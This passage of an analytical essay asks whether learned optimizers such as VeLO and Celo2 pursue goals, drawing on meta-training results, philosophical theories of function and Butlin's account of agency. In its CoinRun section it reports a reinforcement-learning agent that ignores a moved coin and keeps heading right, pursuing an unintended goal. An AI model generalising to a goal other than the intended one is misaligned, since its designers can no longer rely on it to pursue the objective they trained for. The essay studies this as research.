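VeLO's results also get worse relative to other optimizers as runs approach 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training, and worse still beyond that. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it was far more effective than tuned Adam for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than Adam and worse than it had in shorter runs.

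Inability could explain some of this. Huang and colleagues point out that an error in one update changes the starting point of every later one, so small errors can build up over a long run. But another result suggests habit. An earlier version of VeLO, meta-trained on runs of at most 20,000 steps, was unstable on some longer runs. Metz and colleagues made it more stable by collecting gradients over ten steps and applying VeLO once, so that 100,000 steps counted as 10,000, which was within the range used in meta-training. However, combining ten gradients also reduces noise, which may have helped.

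Reinforcement learning was even less like VeLO's meta-training. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward roughly according to how far it moves to the right. When PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, supplied the gradients, VeLO trained the robot to walk, but it earned considerably less reward than with Adam. When Evolution Strategies supplied the gradients, the robot only stood still, as it had before training. VeLO failed to get the robot moving, so this result doesn't show it competently reaching another goal.

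### Running on past the stated end

The most revealing experiment is the comparison of ways to extend a run on 620 tasks. Each task received 20,000 steps in total, divided between two VeLO runs at a random point that was halfway on average. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of starting the second run:

| Option | VeLO's memory | Step count | Stated length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | Kept | Continues | Unchanged | Worst in 52% of tasks |
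| Full reset | Cleared | Restarts at 0 | Length of second run | Second worst |
| Reset the step count | Kept | Restarts at 0 | Length of second run | Best of the four in 25% |
| Raise the stated length | Kept | Continues | Both runs together | Best of the four in 49% |

They also trained each network in a single run of 20,000 steps. This gave the best result in 38% of the tasks and did better than raising the stated length in 54%. A full reset often made the loss spike and then partly recover, whereas continuing unchanged tended to make it diverge slowly.

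Running VeLO past its stated length and raising the stated length start from the same network, memory and loss, and differ only in the length VeLO is given. After a 10,000-step run, another 10,000 steps take the fraction of training completed from 1 to 2 if the stated length is unchanged, but from 0.5 to 1 if it is raised to 20,000. VeLO receives this fraction as nine signals. At the end of an ordinary run, the last two are 0 and −0.76. After another 5,000 steps with the stated length unchanged, both are above 0.99, which never happened in meta-training.

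VeLO also received the trend of the loss throughout. Stopping the loss from rising would have taken little skill, since an optimizer that makes no changes leaves the loss where it is. VeLO can respond to a worsening loss, because it takes smaller steps when a supplied validation loss rises. Both facts are evidence against the view that VeLO was unable to prevent the divergence. The divergence may have been too slow for noisy loss signals to reveal, or VeLO may never have had a chance to learn what to do after the stated end. But if VeLO needed separate practice for that situation, it was not using the loss as a general guide to what to do.

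Researchers could also test whether VeLO's updates depend on the loss or the clock by continuing to run it with a constant loss in place of the real one. If the updates hardly changed, they must have depended on something other than the loss, most likely the clock.

VeLO can also do worse when it starts from a partly trained network than when it starts from random parameters. Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO for 12,000. The loss immediately spiked. VeLO eventually did better than continuing with Adam would have, but worse than it did in 12,000 steps from random parameters. VeLO's steps grow quickly at the start of a run, which suits a random network but probably damages one that is already partly trained. The later recovery shows that VeLO can still recover from a large spike in loss when the run length is within the range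 it was trained on.

### An independent test

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four tasks: classifying ImageNet images, predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting the properties of molecules. VeLO did not consistently beat the others. Its overall score for how quickly it reached a target training loss was 0.19, while Adam's was 1.

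The results also depended on the stated length. Rezk and colleagues set it either to the number of steps the time limit allowed or to 75% of that. On the advert task, VeLO reached the target training loss with the shorter setting but ran out of time with the longer one. On the molecule task, it reached the target only with the longer setting.

On two of the tasks, VeLO and Adam had these losses after the same number of steps:

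| | ImageNet, training | ImageNet, validation | Molecules, training | Molecules, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 0.105 | 1.50 | 0.0153 | 0.0522 |
| Adam | 0.047 | 1.94 | 0.0165 | 0.0515 |

Meta-training selected VeLO for low training loss, and its results on two tasks do not fit an optimizer that competently pursues low validation loss instead. The ImageNet results alone might suggest that other goal, because VeLO ended with more than twice Adam's training loss and the lowest validation loss of all six optimizers. On the molecule task, however, it had the lowest training loss and the *highest* validation loss. Rezk and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for VeLO's good validation results, which is that an optimizer that lowers the training loss less effectively may also overfit less.

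### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning provides a much clearer case of another goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it, avoided the obstacles and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent remains capable but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

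Success rates alone can hide which objective an agent pursues. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin's position varied, but a simple baseline agent got it in 56%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and often reached it only because it was on the way.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. In training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. Moving right looks more like a goal than a habit because the agent adapted its moves to get past enemies and obstacles in levels it had never seen.

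They checked the distinction with the method that Orseau and colleagues developed for telling agents from devices. In a small grid, one policy reliably went to where the goal had been during training, even after the goal had moved. The method gave a probability of more than 0.999 that this policy was an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Its probability of being an agent was only 0.07.

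VeLO's failures are more like those of an agent following a memorised route. It diverges on some tasks, stalls on others and drifts after the stated end of a run, so its failures don't all lead to the same outcome. Among learned optimizers, the closest parallel to the agent that ran past the coin is probably the 2020 optimizer that moved parameters towards zero when doing so no longer lowered the loss. But nobody has shown that it would find a way around obstacles to get them to zero.

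More varied training can prevent both kinds of failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get them wherever they were. If we add the task with h = 10 to the meta-training of the one-number rule, the best α falls to about 0.11, and a single step lowers the loss on that task from 5 to 0.05. The added task made the rule better suited to steep tasks without correcting a wrong goal, because the rule never had one. It still diverges when h is above about 18. The success of broader training is therefore not evidence that the original failure involved a goal.

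### What makes newer optimizers stable?

Newer learned optimizers have overcome many of these failures. Celo2 trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times the size of its meta-training tasks. Moudgil and colleagues also used Celo2 to train agents on Atari video games, where it matched well-tuned AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score. Huang and colleagues' version of Celo2 beat AdamW in 50,000-step runs training image classifiers. Choi and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer on runs of only 160 steps, and it then worked when training a language model for 100,000 steps.

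Much of this stability comes from parts that engineers designed by hand. Suppose, for example, that the one-number rule divides each gradient by its own size, so that every step has a length of 0.26. On the task with h = 10, x goes from 1 to 0.74, 0.48, 0.22 and −0.05, and then alternates between the last two values instead of diverging. If the user also shrinks the step length steadily to zero over ten steps, x ends at −0.02 and the loss at 0.002. With these two changes, neither of which came from meta-training, the same α that made the loss diverge nearly solves the task.

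Wider networks pose a similar problem of scale. A neuron sums its weighted inputs, so if every weight changes by the same amount in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises four times as much with 4,000 inputs as with 1,000. In *Train Small, Generalize Large*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) therefore divided a learned optimizer's updates to hidden layers by the number of inputs, and adjusted the network's starting parameters and output to match. Optimizers meta-trained with this correction could train much wider networks. They also worked on deeper networks and on runs 25 times as long as those in meta-training, which the theory had not predicted. The same designs without the correction often diverged or made little progress. This suggests that many failures on large networks come from steps of the wrong size, which has little to do with the objective the optimizer pursues.

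Learning still contributes something, because normalisation helped Celo2 only when Moudgil and colleagues used it during meta-training. Adding it to a simplified version afterwards raised the validation loss by 0.03, so the benefit depended on the learned network adapting to it.

One variant of Celo2 was identical to Muon except that a learned network, instead of hand-written momentum, supplied the direction that the remaining steps processed. When each was used to train a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but by the end the learned network had made almost no difference. The final validation losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

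Choi and colleagues' optimizer also relies on careful design. It builds each update from a weighted average of past gradients, with weights that cannot be negative, so it has fewer ways to go badly wrong. In their main language-model results, Adam trained the first and last layers. They also extended the optimizer's memory to cover the whole run. With its memory limited to the 63 steps used in meta-training, the optimizer reached a validation loss of 3.82 on a small language model, about the same as Adam's 3.81. With the longer memory, it reached 3.46.

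Celo2 uses neither the loss nor the clock, yet it does better than VeLO on many unfamiliar tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that VeLO uses them to pursue a low final loss, because we might then expect them to help most on unfamiliar tasks, where habits are least reliable. The two optimizers differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter, but there is similar evidence from Celo. Moudgil and colleagues attribute Celo's failure on large tasks to its learned step-size schedule, which uses both the loss and the clock.

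### Drivers on ice, and Adam

A failure on an unfamiliar task does not by itself show that a system has no goal, even when the cause is plainly a habit. A driver who skids on ice for the first time may brake harder out of habit and make the skid worse, but the driver still wants to stop.

However, we can see the driver's goal in other ways. Most drivers who notice that braking is making things worse will try something else, such as easing off the brake or steering towards a snowbank. VeLO's weights are frozen, so it could change its approach only through its memory and its response to the loss, and it rarely seems to do so when training continues past the stated end. We also have plenty of independent evidence about what drivers want, whereas the evidence that VeLO pursues a low loss comes mostly from familiar tasks, where habit would produce the same behaviour.

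With a suitable learning rate, Adam works on networks of very different kinds and sizes, but people don't conclude from this that it pursues low loss more strongly than VeLO does. A simpler explanation for its success is that Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes every gradient 1,000 times as large, but Adam's steps stay almost the same.

Celo2's success on unfamiliar tasks is weak evidence of a goal for the same reason. VeLO's poor performance at 8 billion parameters is likewise weak evidence against one, since badly scaled steps could make an optimizer fail whatever its goal. Bad scaling is a less convincing explanation for VeLO's failure after the stated end of training, because VeLO had already trained those networks successfully and could have kept most of its gains by taking very small steps.

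## Does being selected for an objective give it a goal or only a function?

To say that VeLO *fails* after the stated end of a run, we need a standard that it doesn't meet. A marble that rolls off a table hasn't failed at anything. The purpose VeLO's engineers had in mind is one possible standard. But many philosophers of biology think selection can also set a standard without anyone intending it, as natural selection did for the heart. If they are right, meta-training gives a learned optimizer something it is supposed to do, though this may not be a goal.

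### Explaining a thing by its effects

Most of these theories descend from a formula that Larry Wright proposed in 1973. As Shea (2018) summarises it in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there and S is there because it does F. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because hearts pump blood and that is why animals have them. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but animals don't have hearts because of it, so the noise is only a side effect.

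Selection explains a trait by the past effects of earlier instances of it, so the formula does not make an effect explain its own cause, even though it seems to. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to have offspring with similar hearts.

However, Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Boorse objected in *Wright on functions* (1976) with the case of a leaking gas hose that poisons everyone who comes close enough to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, so on Wright's formula poisoning people is its function. A software version would be an update rule that stays in use only because it crashes the program meant to replace it.

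Later theorists exclude the leak in different ways. Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is the standard source, attaches functions mainly to copies of earlier things, and the leak is not a copy. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the copying requirement and argues that a thing can also get a function by outlasting its rivals because of what it does.

*Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (Garson and Papineau, 2019) illustrates this with a rat among edible red objects and inedible blue ones. One connection in the rat's brain makes it try to eat red objects, and another makes it try to eat blue ones. Only the first brings food, so the brain keeps that connection and loses the other. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, although it never produced a copy of itself.

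One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet no biologist would say that their hardness has a function. In a later paper, Garson replies that a trait has a function only if the rivals affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource. Rocks in a tumbler wear one another down but don't compete for a resource, and the single gas leak has no rivals.

Shea lists three ways an effect can become a function: through evolution, through learning from feedback, or by helping an organism stay alive. The leak in the hose persists because of its effect, but that effect doesn't count as a function because a hose is not an organism. Shea doubts that any single condition would avoid such awkward cases, though the list may look ad hoc.

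### How meta-training supplies a function

*Learning and Selection Processes* (Artiga 2010) gives three conditions for an effect to become a thing's function through selection, and we can check the one-number rule against them. Earlier things of the same kind must have had the effect. A process of copying, variation and interaction with the environment must have favoured them because they had it. This history must also help explain why the present thing exists.

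In the example of Evolution Strategies, the code made two varied copies of α = 0.2, ran both on the two tasks and moved α to 0.24 because the larger copy ended with a lower loss. α has its present value partly because of how earlier values affected the loss, so it has the function of producing low loss on those tasks.

The code discards both trial values, and nobody had tried 0.24 before, so no earlier rule with exactly this value had lowered a loss. This detail fits badly, but Shea's account of learning can handle it because it allows a near miss to reinforce a skill. Someone who almost touches a target may be more likely to touch it next time, and touching it is still the purpose of the learning.

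Meta-training by backpropagation is a harder case because it compares no rival versions. It calculates from a single run how the loss would change if α were slightly different. At α = 0.2 the slope is −4, the same as with Evolution Strategies, and it leads to the same value, 0.24. Garson's theory requires rivals, so it seems to imply that 0.24 has a function if Evolution Strategies found it but not if backpropagation did.

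Andrychowicz and colleagues used backpropagation to reduce the summed training loss, then kept the optimizer with the best validation loss. Only the second step looks like selection on Garson's theory, so the optimizer's function might be to achieve low validation loss. Shea's category of learning from feedback probably covers both steps, so it fits learned optimizers better.

Shea also allows functions that come from deliberate design. VeLO has one, since its engineers set up meta-training to get low final losses. But a function of this kind depends on what the designers wanted. Even a tin opener has one, so having such a function doesn't show whether the thing itself wants anything.

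### New tasks, faults and conflicts

VeLO trains networks that nobody had built when its meta-training ended. Millikan's idea of a derived function can explain how lowering the loss on those networks can be its function. A chameleon's skin mechanism has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a shade of yellow that no chameleon has met before, its new colour has the derived function of hiding it against that yellow. Similarly, VeLO's LSTM produces a new tiny network for each tensor at every step. Each tiny network has the derived function of helping to lower the final loss on the current task, even if that task is new.

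A thing can have a function that it cannot perform. Garson explains that a thing's history determines what its function is, while its present structure determines whether it can perform that function. Suppose a memory fault turns the stored 0.26 into −0.26, so that every step now raises the loss. The rule is malfunctioning because it still has the function of lowering the loss. If somebody had typed in the number on a whim, the same fault would have changed it without causing a malfunction.

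The one-number rule also raises the loss on the task with h = 10, but it isn't malfunctioning there. The rule is unchanged since meta-training, but the conditions differ from those it was meta-trained in. Similarly, lungs don't malfunction when they fail to extract oxygen from water. VeLO's drift after the stated end of a run is probably a failure of this kind.

Some cases fall in between, where an intact device makes a defective product. Millikan notes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a device working in abnormal conditions may produce things that cannot perform their derived functions. VeLO's own weights were intact when it trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, but the tiny networks it produced may have been unable to perform their functions.

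Functions can also conflict. Artiga describes a mouse that eats blackberries on a morning of acid rain, falls ill and learns to avoid blackberries, the most nutritious fruit in its diet. Learning has given it the function of avoiding them, which conflicts with the function of eating well that evolution gave it. The same problem arises for learned optimizers when engineers want low loss after 20,000 steps but can meta-train on only 100. An optimizer that does well early and badly later performs the function it was selected for, but not the one its engineers designed it to perform.

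### Function without pursuit

A heart has a function and can malfunction, but it doesn't pursue anything. An animal's heart can keep beating for hours after a laboratory removes it, if it is supplied with oxygen and nutrients, even though there is no body to send blood to. Zebra stripes are an even clearer case because they don't do anything, yet according to Garson, the leading theory is that their function is to deter biting flies.

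VeLO does do something, so animal behaviour may be a better comparison. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Natural selection leaves an individual with mechanisms that worked for its ancestors, but cannot adjust its behaviour to suit a particular situation. If taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

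Meta-training likewise could not adapt VeLO's behaviour to steps after the stated end of a run, because it never included them. VeLO's behaviour on those steps may be like a sweet tooth in a supermarket, a response that persists outside the conditions in which it was useful.

But people with a sweet tooth do pursue sweet food, even if they don't pursue fitness. If one ice cream shop is closed, they try another. The comparison with VeLO is also imperfect, because no animal can sense its genetic fitness, whereas VeLO receives signals about the loss that meta-training scored. Meta-training could therefore more easily have produced an optimizer that uses those signals to seek low loss than evolution could have produced an animal that seeks fitness.

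Turner's 2022 essay on reward makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Turner suggests that the robot would most directly come to seek reward itself if it already acted for the sake of reward, because training could then strengthen that too. Turner allows that there may be other ways.

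In a later reassessment, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, still holds that reward is not by definition the aim of a system trained on it, but withdraws the supporting argument that a system early in training has not learned about reward and so has no thoughts about it to strengthen. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. The argument still applies to learned optimizers and the meta-objective, because nothing in their inputs describes meta-training or its scores, but it doesn't apply to VeLO and the *inner* loss, which VeLO's inputs do track.

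### The case for a goal

The best argument that selection confers a goal starts from how goals explain actions. When we say that a sailor turned the boat because turning brought it closer to the harbour, we explain the act by one of its effects. Selection explains VeLO's updates in the same way. Its steps shrink near the end of a run because shrinking them there leads to a lower final loss. A marble in a bowl, by contrast, would roll the same way whatever the effects of reaching the bottom. If pursuing an objective means acting in a certain way because of the effects of doing so, VeLO appears to pursue one.

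Zebra stripes seem to undermine this argument, since zebras have stripes because of what stripes do. A defender can answer with a second condition from Shea, that the system produces the outcome *robustly*, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Shea calls an outcome a task function when it is robust and also results from selection, learning or design. VeLO reaches a low loss from many random starting points and on many kinds of task, and its updates depend on the gradients it receives, so low loss is plausibly its task function. Shea uses task functions to explain how internal states can represent things, not to define goals, but they combine a present tendency towards an outcome with a history that explains the tendency.

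This still leaves out the particular occasion. The sailor turns because turning will help now, and wouldn't turn if it led onto rocks. VeLO shrinks its steps because doing so helped in earlier runs, and may do so even in a run where smaller steps don't help. Garson similarly argues that selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but probably not why a particular zebra has them. That zebra's stripes come from its own genes and development. Likewise, meta-training explains why VeLO generally shrinks its steps late in a run, but the immediate cause in any one run is its weights and inputs.

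The defender might reply that human goals often rest on past effects too. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. Past smiles explain the clapping, and we would say that the child claps *in order to* get a smile. But we also expect the child to give up clapping and try something else if the parent stops smiling. A finished learned optimizer has stopped learning in this way. It was more like the child during meta-training, and Butlin and others who ground agency in learning would rely on that period.

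### An accidental duplicate of VeLO

Suppose a failing disk fills up with random bits that happen to match VeLO's weights exactly. On a selected-effects theory, an ordinary download of VeLO inherits its function because it is a copy. Although the accidental file would train every network as VeLO does, it has no function because it is not a copy of anything. So it would not be malfunctioning if a few of its bits later flipped and it began to diverge.

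Selected-effects theorists generally accept this kind of verdict. Shea admits that it is an unwelcome consequence of his view, but argues that it is a fairly tolerable one. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and assembles two monkeys by chance. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. Shea argues that at first neither monkey is really getting it right or wrong. Once the first monkey has fed itself this way for a while, its reaching has helped to keep it alive and has shaped what it learned, so a later miss counts as a failure. Theories that recognise only evolutionary history deny the monkey any functions even after a long life.

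VeLO's duplicate has fewer ways to acquire a function than the monkey does. Its weights don't change with use, so it cannot learn from feedback, and it is not an organism with a life to preserve. It could train ten thousand networks without acquiring a function. On Garson's theory, it might acquire one if engineers compared it with Adam and kept it because it produced lower losses, even though the duplicate itself would be unchanged.

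We can accept that VeLO and its duplicate differ in function solely because of their histories, since a banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. It is harder to accept that they differ in their goals, because we normally expect a goal to make some difference to what a thing does next, and VeLO and its duplicate would make the same updates in every possible run.

### A step size found by search

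Suppose an engineer picks the step size for the one-number tasks by trying ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The summed loss is lowest at 0.3, where it is 0.325, compared with 0.400 at 0.2 and 0.900 at 0.4, and it rises to 18 at 1.0, so the engineer keeps 0.3. Users of Celo2 do much the same when they try seven step sizes and keep the best.

The philosopher Justine Kingsbury describes a similar case, in which someone considers two hypotheses, accepts one and discards the other. She calls this sorting rather than selection because neither hypothesis reproduces. Garson and Papineau reply that reproduction isn't necessary. They would presumably say that 0.3 has the function of lowering the loss, since it was chosen over nine other candidates for one place in the program because it left the lowest loss. Theorists who require reproduction could still say that 0.3 gets a function from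 the engineer's purpose.

One way to exclude the search would be to require *cumulative* selection, in which each round builds on the last, as in the evolution of the eye. This test would exclude a single round of ten trials but not Evolution Strategies. But Garson and Papineau point out that it might also exclude the dark wings of the peppered moth. In Manchester, pollution favoured dark moths, which grew from a small minority in the 1840s to more than 90% of the population by the 1890s. This was probably just a change in how common one colour was, yet many people would say the dark wings have the function of camouflage.

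Selected-effects theorists therefore can't easily deny that 0.3 has a function, and they lose little by accepting it, since functions are common and a heart valve has one too. The problem is for anyone who infers a goal directly from a function. If being selected for low loss were enough for pursuing it, the number 0.3 would pursue low loss, and so would any learning rate for Adam that a laboratory chose by trying a few values and keeping the best. To say that VeLO pursues low loss and 0.3 does not, we need a difference besides selection, such as how VeLO uses its inputs or how meta-training connected each update with the ones that follow it.

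## Does meta-training over whole runs make it an agent?

Training shaped more of VeLO's behaviour than it does for a step size that somebody picked from a list. Meta-training scored VeLO on complete runs, in which each update changed the network and therefore the gradients VeLO received next. On Butlin's account, which revises an older one by the philosopher Fred Dretske, learning of this kind turns a system into an agent.

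### Dretske's bird

For Dretske, an action is behaviour that thought controls, and a system needs to learn before its thoughts can control anything. Butlin breaks this down into three conditions: the system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its surroundings, it learns to produce a certain output when it is in those states, and it learns this partly because of the correlation.

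Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at a few, likes them, and learns to eat them selectively. The state now causes pecking because it coincided with red pellets in the past. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets and that eating them is an action.

A thermostat also has a state that occurs at low temperatures and switches on the heating, but its maker set up the connection. Evolution set up the connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dretske counts neither as an agent, because neither connection came from learning. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning is required. The simplest answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying and adds that agents may need some independence from what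 their designers knew. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) also casts doubt on the learning requirement, and suggests that engineers could preload a machine with states "destined" to acquire the right representational properties.

Some learned optimizers resemble the bird more than the thermostat. Several that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed had a memory state associated with large gradients, and that state made the steps smaller relative to the gradient. Meta-training, rather than an engineer, produced that connection, presumably because smaller steps in that state led to lower losses. If so, the optimizer meets all three conditions, and its smaller steps are actions in Dretske's sense.

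### Butlin's revision

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has some internal pattern that goes with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore passes, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

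- Learning helps to explain why it responds to certain inputs with certain outputs.
- The learning process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, whose function is to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

An output has instrumental value if it makes a good result possible later. DQN, a system that reached human-level performance on Atari games, learned such outputs by a method called Q-learning. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards removing this error:

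R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose going left in a game earns 1 point and ends the game, while going right earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. The first time the system opens the chest, its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for going right rises to 2.25. The estimate for going left can't exceed 1, so the system now ranks going right higher, even though going right earns no immediate reward.

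Butlin applies the two conditions to a range of systems:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs do not affect its later inputs |
| DQN | Yes | Q-learning passes credit for rewards back to earlier actions |
| Monte Carlo control | Yes | The total reward after an action depends on where the action led |
| A system that solves bandit problems | Generally no | Its choices earn rewards but do not change its situation |
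| A supervised imitator of an agent | No | Instrumental value shaped its training data, not its learning process |
| An agent that has stopped learning | Yes | Its outputs still result from the earlier learning |

Monte Carlo control plays many complete episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and favours the actions with the best averages. It never represents which situation an action leads to. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards.

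VeLO's weights no longer change, so whether it is an agent depends on whether a system that has stopped learning can be one. Butlin considers reserving agency for systems that can still learn, but prefers to define agents by their actions and actions by how they came about. On this definition, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, frozen systems generally don't count as agents.

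### Giving the one-number rule a second step

Butlin doesn't apply these conditions to learned optimizers, so the verdicts from here on extend the account. At first sight, a learned optimizer is much more like DQN than AlexNet, because it takes a gradient as input and changes the network, which affects the next gradient. But the second condition is about the learning process, so a verdict also depends on how meta-training works.

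The one-number rule fails the second condition because its run ends after a single step, but a second step is enough to change this. If the meta-objective is the summed loss of the two tasks after two steps, it equals

(1 − α)⁴/2 + 2(1 − 4α)⁴

and the best α is about 0.32 instead of 0.26. Raising α now affects the result in two ways. Both steps subtract a larger share of the gradient, and the larger first step also changes the second gradient. On the task with h = 1 and α = 0.2, the two gradients are 1 and 0.8. If they stayed the same, raising α by 0.01 would lower the final x by 0.018. It actually lowers x by 0.016, because the second gradient falls to 0.79.

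A meta-training method that leaves out this change is ignoring how an output affects a later input. Andrychowicz and colleagues did exactly this when they treated the gradients as if they did not depend on the rule. The table compares their shortcut with two other methods on the two-step meta-objective:

| Method | Slope at α = 0.2 | Where α settles | Summed loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backpropagation | −1.28 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
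| Backpropagation with gradients treated as fixed | −1.92 | 0.51 | 2.21 |
| Evolution Strategies, perturbations of 0.01 | −1.29 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

With the shortcut, α settles at a value where the loss on the steep task ends higher than it started. The first step takes x from 1 to −1.02, and the second takes it back to 1.04. The two gradients are 4 and −4.09, so if they really were fixed, changing α would hardly move the final x.

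Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided most of this problem by summing the losses from every step. On the same two tasks, α then settles at 0.278 with the shortcut and 0.273 without it. But they also backpropagated through only 20 steps at a time, in runs of 100. An update at step 15 got credit or blame only for losses up to step 20, and nothing carried credit from one 20-step segment to an earlier one. Each Q-learning update also uses only the next step, but its estimates carry credit further back each time the system replays a sequence.

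Their optimizer is therefore a borderline case. Its training accounted for how an update affects later losses by moving the parameters, but only over a few steps, and it ignored how the update changes later gradients. Unlike AlexNet, the rule did at least train on gradients that its own updates had produced. Researchers still use short segments of this kind, as in *Enhancing Fractional Gradient Descent with Learned Optimizers* (2025).

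### Reinforcement learning and Evolution Strategies

The clearest case for agency comes from an optimizer trained by reinforcement learning. *Learning to Optimize* (Li and Malik, 2016) treats each update as an action, and the current parameters, recent gradients and recent changes in the loss as the state. Training minimizes the sum of the losses over a run, with early and late losses weighted equally. Li and Malik meta-trained a network with 50 hidden units on runs of 40 steps. On logistic regression, a simple classification task, it beat gradient descent and momentum at almost every step, and it kept working on much longer runs.

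Their method, guided policy search, alternates between two stages. The first estimates from sample runs how updates change the situation and uses the estimates to calculate better runs. The second trains the network to reproduce those runs "in a standard supervised fashion". The first stage uses the kind of information that Butlin's second condition requires. The second resembles imitation, but it isn't imitation in Butlin's sense, which means copying behaviour that somebody has already worked out. Guided policy search calculates the target runs itself and recalculates them every round from what the network did, so the whole process is sensitive to instrumental value.

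At first, though, the targets were runs of hand-written momentum with well-chosen settings, so the network was an imitator, as Celo2 was when Huang and colleagues had it copy Muon. On Butlin's view, such systems would start to become agents only as their own results began to shape their training.

Evolution Strategies, the method used to train VeLO, keeps no record of gradients or updates and compares only the final losses of two versions of the optimizer. Its slope in the table still almost matches that of exact backpropagation. The final loss reflects every effect that early updates had on later gradients, so the method accounts for those effects without measuring each one.

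Of the cases Butlin discusses, Monte Carlo control is the closest to Evolution Strategies, because both learn from total reward. Butlin accepts it as an agent because the situations an action leads to influence learning by affecting the total reward. The same reasoning covers Evolution Strategies. However, Monte Carlo control keeps a separate total for each action in each situation, so it can learn that a particular action was worth taking in a particular situation, whereas Evolution Strategies can learn only that one version of the whole rule did better than another. Butlin also restates the account in terms of goals, saying that a system with a goal "stores information about relationships between inputs and subsequent feedback", which Evolution Strategies does not do.

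VeLO therefore qualifies if later effects only have to influence the learning, but not if the learning process has to record them. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the condition, which is to pick out systems that produce outputs because of what those outputs lead to. A more detailed record would speed up meta-training but produce much the same rule.

A problem with this reading is that natural selection also works with totals, since it depends on how many offspring an organism leaves over its whole life. If totals are enough, all that separates VeLO from the scarlet gilia is that meta-training counts as learning and evolution does not. Butlin calls AlexNet's training learning because it consists of systematic changes that respond to feedback, improve performance, and happen because engineers designed the system to change in this way. Meta-training fits this description too,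 but a critic could reasonably ask why agency should depend on whether engineers designed the process.

### Does a tuned step size qualify too?

An engineer might try ten step sizes for plain gradient descent, each for a complete run of 10,000 steps, and keep the one with the lowest final loss. This choice depends on how early updates affect later gradients, just as Evolution Strategies does. If that is enough for VeLO to meet the second condition, the tuned step size appears to meet it too.

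Butlin's verdict on bandits applies to the system that does the choosing. Choosing between ten step sizes might count as a bandit problem, because every run starts afresh, but the engineer's search does that choosing, and the step size is one of the options. Once the step size is in use, each of its updates does change the next gradient. Evolution Strategies could equally be described as a search among a vast number of options, so a reply that appeals to bandits would also apply to optimizers meta-trained that way.

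A better reply uses the first condition, because far more of VeLO's selectivity is learned than a tuned step size's. A tuned step size responds to gradients because somebody wrote a formula that multiplies them, and the search set only the strength of that response. Meta-training determined how VeLO's response varies with the trend of the loss, the time left in the run and much else.

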